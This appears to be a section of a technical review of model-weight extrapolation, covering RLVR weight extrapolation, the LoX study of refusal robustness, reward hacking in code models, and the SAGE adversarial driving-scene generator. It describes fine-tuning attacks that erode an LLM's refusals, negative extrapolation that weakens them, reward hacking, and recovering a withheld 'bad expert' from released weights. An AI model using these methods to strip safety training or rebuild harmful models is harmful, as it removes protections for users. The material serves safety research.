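At λ = 0.5, the blend's random error is 0.71 times that of a single expert, because the two experts' errors partly cancel. The factor rises to 1.58 at λ = 1.5, 2.24 at λ = 2 and 5 at λ = 4. Adding half of an expert's own vector multiplies its error by 1.5, close to the 1.58 for blending at λ = 1.5, so noise alone gives little reason to prefer one operation over the other.

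However, subtracting one expert's vector from the other's can remove much of the useful signal while leaving the noise. Take two preference vectors of length 1 at an angle of 30°, each with a random error of length 0.3. Their true difference has length 0.52, while the error in that difference is about 0.42. Extrapolating along it therefore amplifies almost as much noise as preference. For this reason, it helps to train opposed experts on clearly different rewards and to measure the angle between their vectors before extrapolating.

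Even a perfectly estimated direction fails eventually. In a network layer, both the weights W and the input x change during training, since x comes from earlier layers that are changing too. If both change steadily, the layer's output after t steps is

$$(W_0 + t\,\Delta W)(x_0 + t\,\Delta x) = W_0x_0 + t\,(\Delta W x_0 + W_0\Delta x) + t^2\,\Delta W\Delta x$$

Wang and colleagues measured the last term, which is quadratic in distance, and found it negligible within the range of training. Tripling the distance multiplies that term by nine but only triples the linear term. Their theoretical bound on how far the training gradient deviates from a fixed direction also has one part that grows with distance from the starting weights and another that grows with the square of that distance.

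A little more training corrects much of the drift. Wang and colleagues alternated 20 steps of real training with 100 extrapolated ones. After 180 real steps, the model scored above 38% on AIME 2024, a level that ordinary training needed 1,100 steps to reach. Developers of opposed experts could similarly fine-tune an extrapolated model briefly, but they would need a reward for the behaviour they want from it, and they would lose some of the convenience of adjusting the model without retraining.

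Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) extrapolated much further without such corrections in *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training*. Their method, RELEX, stacks the changes in each weight matrix at every observed training step and finds the one direction that accounts for most of them. It then fits a straight line to the distance travelled along that direction and discards everything else.

Wei and colleagues observed the first 75 of 500 training steps of a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model and predicted its weights at step 500. The predicted model solved 71.6% of problems on the MATH benchmark, compared with 71.5% for the fully trained one. In some cases they predicted up to 20 times beyond the observed steps, and accuracy still improved.

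They attribute the range to removing noise. Their ablations support this, but the effect is modest. Fitting lines to the raw weights gave 70.7% at step 500, and keeping five directions instead of one gave 70.6%. The raw version also kept improving up to step 500, almost seven times the observed distance, so noise in the discarded directions can't fully explain why Wang and colleagues saw a peak at three times the distance. The two studies used different models and tests, and a line fitted to 75 checkpoints is less sensitive to one unusual checkpoint than a line through two.

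The choice of curve mattered far more than the number of directions. When Wei and colleagues fitted a polynomial instead of a straight line, accuracy fell to 17.8% at step 200 and 0.1% at step 500. A polynomial can bend to fit small irregularities in the early steps, which can make its predictions for later steps very inaccurate.

Extrapolating predictions instead of weights gave mixed results. Wang and colleagues applied the same formula to the logits of two checkpoints, which makes the earlier checkpoint an anti-expert. Average accuracy across four mathematics and coding benchmarks was 46.7%, compared with 44.8% for ordinary training. When Wei and colleagues tried the method on their 1.5-billion-parameter model after 15% of training, the model solved 64.9% of MATH problems, compared with 70.4% when they extrapolated the weights from two checkpoints.

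All of these experiments extend training on one reward, and none subtracts a second expert. They support adding a preference vector, at least when training is unfinished. They provide much less evidence about SAGE's extended line, where the extrapolated model isn't expected to match the result of any longer training run.

### Strengthening only the main directions

*LoX* (Perin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether noise makes a preference vector break down when developers add too much of the vector. The experiment started with a version of Llama 2 trained with DPO to refuse harmful requests.

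For each weight matrix, they used singular value decomposition, which splits the model's preference vector, Δ, into a sum of simple patterns in order of size. They then added φ times the largest k patterns to the trained model:

$$W = W_{\text{ref}} + \Delta + \phi\,\text{Proj}_k(\Delta)$$

They chose k by finding how few patterns were enough to restore the trained model's refusals. For their main model, the answer was six.

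The outputs turned into nonsense at φ = 1.25 with the full vector, but with only the top six patterns they stayed coherent at 1.25 and began to break down at 1.5. Perin and colleagues suggest that the smaller patterns are mostly noise. However, there is no sharp point at which the outputs break down. The researchers rated answers for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Patterns added | φ | Helpfulness | Perin and colleagues' description |
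|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.08 | Normal |
| Top six | 1.25 | 1.79 | Coherent |
| Top six | 1.5 | 1.63 | Broken |
| All | 1 | 1.60 | Coherent |
| All | 1.25 | 1.53 | Broken |

The second "broken" setting in this order of φ scores about the same as the full vector at φ = 1, which is called coherent. Both methods lose quality well before the text becomes nonsense.

The top six patterns may also hold up longer simply because they move the weights less. On average, the top ten make up only 39% of the vector's length in this model. Adding the top six at φ = 1.25 therefore moves the weights by less than half the vector's length, while adding everything at the same φ moves them by 1.25 times its length. A fair test would compare the two methods when both move the weights the same distance.

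Perin and colleagues' results include one rough comparison of this kind. They fine-tuned the models on ten examples meant to make them completely obedient, then measured the share of harmful requests the models fulfilled. Adding all the patterns at φ = 0.5 moves the weights about as far as adding the top six at φ = 1.25. The first left the rate at 51% and the second at 42%, but the three runs behind the 42% average gave 12%, 38% and 77%. On this attack, the top patterns show no clear advantage once we account for how far the weights move.

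The stable range also varied between models. A Mistral model, trained on the same number of safety examples but for one pass instead of three, produced nonsense when extrapolated beyond φ = 0.5, even with only its top patterns.

### Moving away from a bad expert

Developers often have an easier time producing a fault than removing it. Zheng and colleagues suggest using this to reduce reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward in a way its developers didn't intend. Their loose tests reward slow programs as if they were good solutions, so training on them strengthens the habit. They take the difference between the two experts and continue past the strict one:

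$$\theta = \theta_{\text{strict}} + k\,(\theta_{\text{strict}} - \theta_{\text{loose}})$$

This is the extended line with λ = 1 + k. Subtracting the loose expert is like subtracting the toxic model in DExperts, except that it happens in the weights. Both code experts learned to write programs in the required format, so that skill largely cancels out of the difference. Adding more of the strict expert's own vector would instead amplify everything it learned.

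The method reduced slow programs further than strict training had, and the correct programs ran somewhat faster. But it produced more wrong answers, and the number of solved problems barely changed. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that a direction that controls one behaviour may change others.

It is also unclear how much of what the method removed was reward hacking. The strict reward gives nothing for a slow program, so a model trained on it has no incentive to write one. It probably still writes some slow programs because it can't find a faster algorithm. Pushing the model away from these may make it attempt fast algorithms that it can't get right, which would explain the extra wrong answers. A more demanding test would use a fault that even the strict reward misses, because developers couldn't avoid that fault by training on the strict reward instead.

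Zheng and colleagues interpolated smoothly between an expert trained for first-try success and one trained for success within several tries, but extrapolating beyond either expert brought only modest gains.

LoX applies a related idea to safety by moving the safety-trained model further from its version before safety training. Perin and colleagues wanted refusals to survive later fine-tuning, which can weaken them even when the new data is harmless. They fine-tuned the model on Dolly, a set of ordinary instructions, and then sent it 100 harmful requests. It fulfilled 52% of them without extrapolation and 7% with it. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, the rates were 63% and 9%. Extrapolation lowered the model's helpfulness before fine-tuning on Dolly, but not after.

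On the attack that trains for obedience, however, a little extrapolation made the model fulfill more harmful requests. The rate was 84% with no extrapolation, 98% with φ = 0.5, 94% with φ = 0.75 and 47% with φ = 1. For a version with about a third as much safety training, extrapolation at φ = 1.25 raised the rate from 69% to 81%. A developer who tested only the main setting on the main model would have missed both increases.

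The same operation can weaken refusals if φ is negative. Perin and colleagues argue that this adds little risk, since anyone who can calculate the vector must already have the model from before safety training.

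## Whether the extreme outputs are valid and useful

A generated traffic scene is useful if a driving system can learn from it, or if it reveals a weakness that could cause a crash on a real road. To test whether SAGE's scenes help a system learn, Nie and colleagues trained driving systems on them in simulation.

### Training a driver on SAGE's scenes

They trained the driver by reinforcement learning on 300 scenes and kept another 70 for testing. After each training episode, the software stored the driver's path. SAGE aimed each new adversary at the most recent of these paths, so the attacks changed as the driver improved.

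The attacks also became more frequent and more intense. The chance of meeting an adversary rose from 10% to 90% by the halfway point of training, and the weight on danger rose from 0.5 to 1. Nie and colleagues chose this schedule because frequent, aggressive attacks can destabilise training early on. A driver that trains on little else may also lose its ability to handle ordinary traffic.

They trained three more drivers for comparison, one in recorded traffic only, one against CAT's adversaries, and one against adversaries from a simple rule that bends another car's path across the driver's route. Each cell in the table gives the crash rate followed by the share of the route completed.

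| Driver trained on | Normal traffic | SAGE's most aggressive scenes | CAT's scenes | Rule's scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 0.16 / 0.77 | 0.31 / 0.69 | 0.31 / 0.68 | 0.33 / 0.66 |
| CAT | 0.18 / 0.67 | 0.37 / 0.58 | 0.30 / 0.66 | 0.39 / 0.63 |
| Recorded traffic only | 0.23 / 0.72 | 0.44 / 0.62 | 0.45 / 0.67 | 0.46 / 0.64 |
| Rule | 0.13 / 0.63 | 0.33 / 0.50 | 0.35 / 0.57 | 0.29 / 0.56 |

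In each generator's scenes, including SAGE's, the driver trained on that generator crashed least often, which suggests that drivers partly adapt to one generator's adversaries. Results in the other generators' scenes are therefore better evidence of whether training on SAGE is useful. The SAGE driver crashed far less often in those scenes than the driver trained without adversaries, and in CAT's scenes it crashed almost as rarely as CAT's own driver.

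Crash rates alone favour timid drivers. The rule's driver had the fewest crashes in normal traffic, but it averaged a speed of 6.0, compared with 9.3 for SAGE's driver, and covered much less of the route. Dividing the crash rate by the share of the route completed gives a rough rate per full route. This rate is 0.21 for both drivers in normal traffic, while in the rule's own scenes it is 0.51 for SAGE's driver and 0.53 for the rule's. No driver clearly beats SAGE's on this measure in any of the four settings, though the measure is crude because a crash may itself cut a route short.

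It is less clear why SAGE's driver did well. No driver trained on SAGE at a fixed setting, so the benefit could come from the gradual increase in intensity, from more plausible scenes, or from both. If the gradual increase is responsible, that supports making the intensity adjustable. The test scenes were also new to the drivers but apparently not to SAGE, whose experts trained on all 370 scenes.

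The training schedule stops at the aggressive expert. Nie and colleagues recommend extrapolated scenes for rigorous stress testing, but they didn't train or test any driver on them. A direct test would be to train two drivers on the same schedule, extend it past the aggressive expert for only one of them, and compare both in scenes from an unrelated generator.

### Scenes with a way out

A more dangerous scene isn't always better for training. In *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026), researchers fine-tuned two driving systems on scenes aimed at each system's weaknesses. A solver had found an escape path in every scene. Crash rates fell from 28.0% to 12.2% for SparseDrive and from 37.5% to 19.2% for DiffusionDrive.

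Another experiment used dangerous scenes that were not aimed at either system. The example path in each scene was the one the car had originally driven, with no reaction to the threat. SparseDrive's crash rate fell only to 19.1%, and DiffusionDrive's was 38.8%, no better than before. The comparison changes both the aim and the example path, so it can't show which mattered more. SAGE's driver learns by trial and error and needs no example path, but it can't learn to avoid a crash from scenes where the crash is unavoidable.

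*SaFeR* (Cui, Liang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a crash could be avoided by running each scene twice. In the first run, the car under test replays its recorded path, which gives the collision rate. In the second, a driving system that can react controls the car, and the solution rate is the share of scenes it completes without a crash.

| Generator | Collision rate | Solution rate |
|---|---|---|
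| Adv-BMT | 91.5% | 32.4% |
| SaFeR without its feasibility limit | 82.7% | 52.7% |
| SaFeR | 76.1% | 86.5% |

SaFeR builds the adversary's path in small steps. At each step, it considers only the 20 most likely movements under a model of normal traffic. A separate network estimates whether the car under test could still avoid a crash after each one. Among the movements where it could, SaFeR picks the one that brings the cars closest together.

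The solution rate shows only that one driving system failed to avoid most of Adv-BMT's crashes, not that they were theoretically unavoidable, as Cui and colleagues describe them. That system also supplied some of the data for SaFeR's escape network, which may have helped SaFeR in this comparison. Even so, the fall from 86.5% to 52.7% is large, and it comes from removing only the feasibility limit from the same generator.

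Another experiment with SaFeR is relevant to extrapolation. Letting it choose from the 50 most likely movements instead of the 20 most likely made the scenes much less realistic and only slightly more dangerous. The gap between its speeds and those of recorded traffic roughly tripled, while the collision rate rose by only 3.3 percentage points.

The rule-based expert got through about 80% of SAGE's most aggressive scenes without a crash, so most of those crashes were avoidable. This may not hold for extrapolated models, because SAGE's adversarial reward is highest for early collisions, which Nie and colleagues describe as typically harder to avoid. For example, a car travelling at 15 m/s and braking at 7 m/s² needs about two seconds to stop, so an adversary that hits it after one second earns a very high reward but doesn't give the driver enough time to stop. Strengthening the preference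 for early collisions could therefore raise the collision rate by producing scenes in which no driver could avoid a crash.

### Measuring plausibility

SAGE's main measure of realism is the same penalty its experts were trained on. A model can score well on it by avoiding the faults it covers while behaving badly in ways it misses. For instance, the penalty treats acceleration along the road and sideways acceleration separately, with thresholds of 7 and 6 m/s². A car that reaches both thresholds at once needs a total of 9.2 m/s² from its tyres, or 0.94 times gravity, but tyres on dry asphalt provide about 0.8 times gravity.

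If this impossible manoeuvre lasts one second of an eight-second path, the penalty reduces the aggressive expert's reward by only about 0.1 points. A collision half a second earlier adds about 0.56 points, so the impossible path gets the higher reward.

SAGE's motion differs more from recorded traffic in some respects as λ rises. Nie and colleagues take these larger Wasserstein distances as a sign that SAGE finds rare but coherent driving. Implausible driving could equally produce them, because the Wasserstein distance measures only the average size of a shift. The distance is 0.5 whether 10% of cars brake 5 m/s² harder or 1% brake 50 m/s² harder, which no car can do.

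The results for other generators show that these measures agree poorly, so none of them alone can establish that a scene is plausible. KING, an earlier generator, is the closest to the recordings in acceleration, but its distance in speed is 255.5, while every other generator's is below 10. CAT is closer to recorded traffic than SAGE's most aggressive setting in both acceleration and speed, yet its behaviour penalty is six times as high.

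Checks based on vehicle physics depend less on the training reward. In *Evaluating Physical Consistency and Plausibility in Generative Scenario Models for Autonomous Driving*, Mammen, Kayatas and Wagner (2026) tested a generator trained on about 44,600 highway manoeuvres. They checked each generated path against limits on tyre grip, sideways acceleration and sideways jerk (how abruptly the sideways acceleration changes). They compared the pass rate of the generated paths with that of the recordings, because real drivers sometimes exceed such limits too.

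Five of the six kinds of manoeuvre passed about as often as the recordings. For the sixth, a car crossing several lanes from one particular side, the share within the jerk limit fell from 98.3% to 76.6%. Mammen and colleagues suspect that the model had too few examples of this manoeuvre and that jerk magnifies small errors. Scarcity can't be the whole explanation, because the mirror-image manoeuvre passed slightly more often than its recordings did. Still, the result is a concern for extrapolation, which is meant to produce rare manoeuvres. SAGE's penalty has no term for jerk, so checking the jerk in its scenes would give new information.

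*Collision Snapshot Guided Time-Reversed Safety-Critical Scenario Generation* (2026) describes a related failure in a competing generator trained only on normal traffic. When that generator started from implausible positions, its paths became less realistic and left the road more often. Extrapolation may fail differently, because it changes the weights, whereas in this case the inputs were unfamiliar.

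### Real crashes and human judges

A physically possible path may still not resemble a real accident. In *RCG*, Stoler, Yang and colleagues (2025) extracted the movements of 385 road users from surveillance videos of 144 real crashes. They used these to refine a network that recognises unsafe behaviour, which then selected the adversary's path in two existing generators, CAT and SEAL. Drivers trained on the resulting scenes had success rates 9.2% higher on average across seven test settings. Paths that resemble real crashes therefore seem to be better for training than the paths most likely to cause a crash.

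The crash data also make it unclear what SAGE's dial should control. Of the 117 behaviours that Stoler and colleagues labelled unsafe, 83 involved no manoeuvre, 20 were swerves and 14 were braking. An inattentive driver isn't an extreme version of an aggressive one, so increasing aggression may make SAGE less likely to generate a common kind of accident. These proportions don't represent all crashes, however, because the researchers left out unavoidable collisions and favoured videos with subtle behaviour.

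Human judges can notice oddities that no formula covers, but their ratings depend on how the researchers run the study. In *Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), 30 licensed drivers judged scenes from the generator ScenGE to be highly realistic and dangerous. In *SafeGen* (2026), another group of 30 drivers rated ScenGE's scenes as less realistic and less threatening than those from the study's own generator. Each team's generator did well in that team's study, but both results may be right, since a scene can be realistic and dangerous yet less so than another.

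The *SafeGen* study's design is worth copying. Each driver watched ten dangerous scenes mixed with 40 ordinary ones, without knowing when a threat would come. *From Particles to Perils* (2026) adds two useful features: drivers who find a video unrealistic must explain why, and the researchers measure how much the drivers agree. Nie and colleagues could similarly show judges a mix of recorded traffic, scenes from each expert, and extrapolated scenes.

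Language models could judge many more scenes than people can. Wu, Lu and Arrieta (2025) tested this idea in *A Tool for Benchmarking Large Language Models' Robustness* by altering driving scenes and asking models to assess their realism. Some models were more robust than others, so a developer would need to test a model before relying on its judgments.

### Faster programs and pools of blends

The usefulness of an extrapolated code model is easier to check, because a computer can run its programs. Zheng and colleagues compared their strict expert with the extrapolated model at λ = 2 on the 141 medium and hard problems that both had solved, timing the programs on the five largest tests for each problem. The extrapolated model's programs were 1.14 times as fast on average (95% confidence interval 1.04 to 1.27), which means they took about 12% less time.

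On problems where the strict expert's program took more than a second, the speed-up was 1.30. Part of this larger gain may be due to chance, because these problems include some that the strict expert happened to solve badly, and a second attempt by almost any model would tend to be faster.

Zheng and colleagues also asked a language model to explain the clearer improvements. It attributed 48% of them to better algorithms or data structures and 33% to smaller optimizations, such as faster reading of input. Extrapolation thus seems to give the generated code faster methods as well as small optimizations.

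The comparison leaves out every problem that only one of the models solved, so it would exclude any case where extrapolation turned a slow, correct program into a fast, wrong one. λ = 2 also lies outside the range from −0.5 to 1.5, where the share of solved problems stayed nearly flat. A user who needs one correct program may prefer the strict expert, but someone who can test several programs and keep the fastest has more to gain from λ = 2.

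Pooling blends also depends on whether the user can recognise a good program. For the 3.3% gain mentioned earlier, a problem counted as solved if any of 250 programs was correct. In practice, someone must choose which programs to submit. Zheng and colleagues filtered them with the example tests that come with each problem, which kept part of the gain when they allowed fewer submissions. They matched the number of programs across methods but not the computing time, so the pool may have taken longer to run.

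### Who sets the dial

Some of these methods require a deliberately bad expert, such as the loose code expert or the toxic model in DExperts. A developer who builds such a model in order to subtract it also makes it possible to add it. If the blending formula runs from the bad expert to the good one, a user only has to set λ = 0 to get the bad expert's output.

Keeping the bad expert private may not prevent this. Suppose a developer releases the strict code expert and the model extrapolated to λ = 1.5, but withholds the loose expert. The extrapolated weights are 1.5θ_strict − 0.5θ_loose, so anyone can calculate

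$$\theta_{\text{loose}} = 3\,\theta_{\text{strict}} - 2\,\theta(1.5)$$

Any two models on the line determine all the others, apart from rounding errors in the stored weights. Someone who has the weights of two models can therefore extend the line in both directions and test the results, even without knowing either model's λ. A limit on λ works only while users reach the model through a service that the developer controls.

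The choice of aggressiveness setting in a driving scenario generator can distort a safety test. In SAGE's tests, the trained driver crashed more than twice as often at the most aggressive setting as at the mildest. A manufacturer could choose a mild setting to make its car look safe, or a critic could extrapolate to settings so extreme that any car would fail.

### Limits, checks and tests across the range

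The simplest safeguard is to limit λ to a range narrower than the stable range. Developers would need to set the permitted range separately for each pair of experts, because stable ranges vary so much.

A developer needs to test many settings across the permitted range, not just its ends. In one of the LoX experiments described earlier, the model fulfilled more harmful requests with partial extrapolation than with none or with the full amount. Each setting also needs enough outputs to detect rare failures. If 300 independent outputs contain no failure, a developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. Testing 11 settings to this standard takes 3,300 outputs. Five dials with 11 settings each have 161,051 combinations, which would take about 48 million outputs to test. Offering users a few tested presets is therefore more practical than letting them move every dial freely.

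Output checks can catch failures that tests of the range miss. SAGE needs to check paths against the map, because even its trained experts sometimes propose invalid ones, and a blended or extrapolated model may do so more often. The software could discard invalid candidates before choosing a path, but this filter could hide a badly damaged generator. If only a tenth of the candidates were valid, and their validity were independent, a batch of 32 would still contain a valid path 97% of the time. The developer should therefore also record how many candidates the filter rejects.

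SaFeR's escape test is an output check of this kind, and its effect on the solution rate is direct evidence that such checks can work. They can also require several attempts for each accepted scene. *CriticalScenes* (2026) attempted 1,060 threatening interactions in photorealistic scenes, found feasible paths for 979, and accepted 188 after further selection, automatic quality checks and visual inspection.

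Nie and colleagues ran all their experiments in a simulator, and Zheng and colleagues ran theirs only on competitive programming. Neither group tested a limit on λ in a deployed product, where users may look for settings the developer didn't expect.

For safety tests, the tester could fix the settings before seeing how the car performs and report the results at every setting. Since λ = 1 means something different for each generator, a regulator would do better to specify measurable properties of the scenes than a value of λ. These could include the share of scenes that a reference driver can survive and the share in which vehicles stay within the limits of tyre grip.
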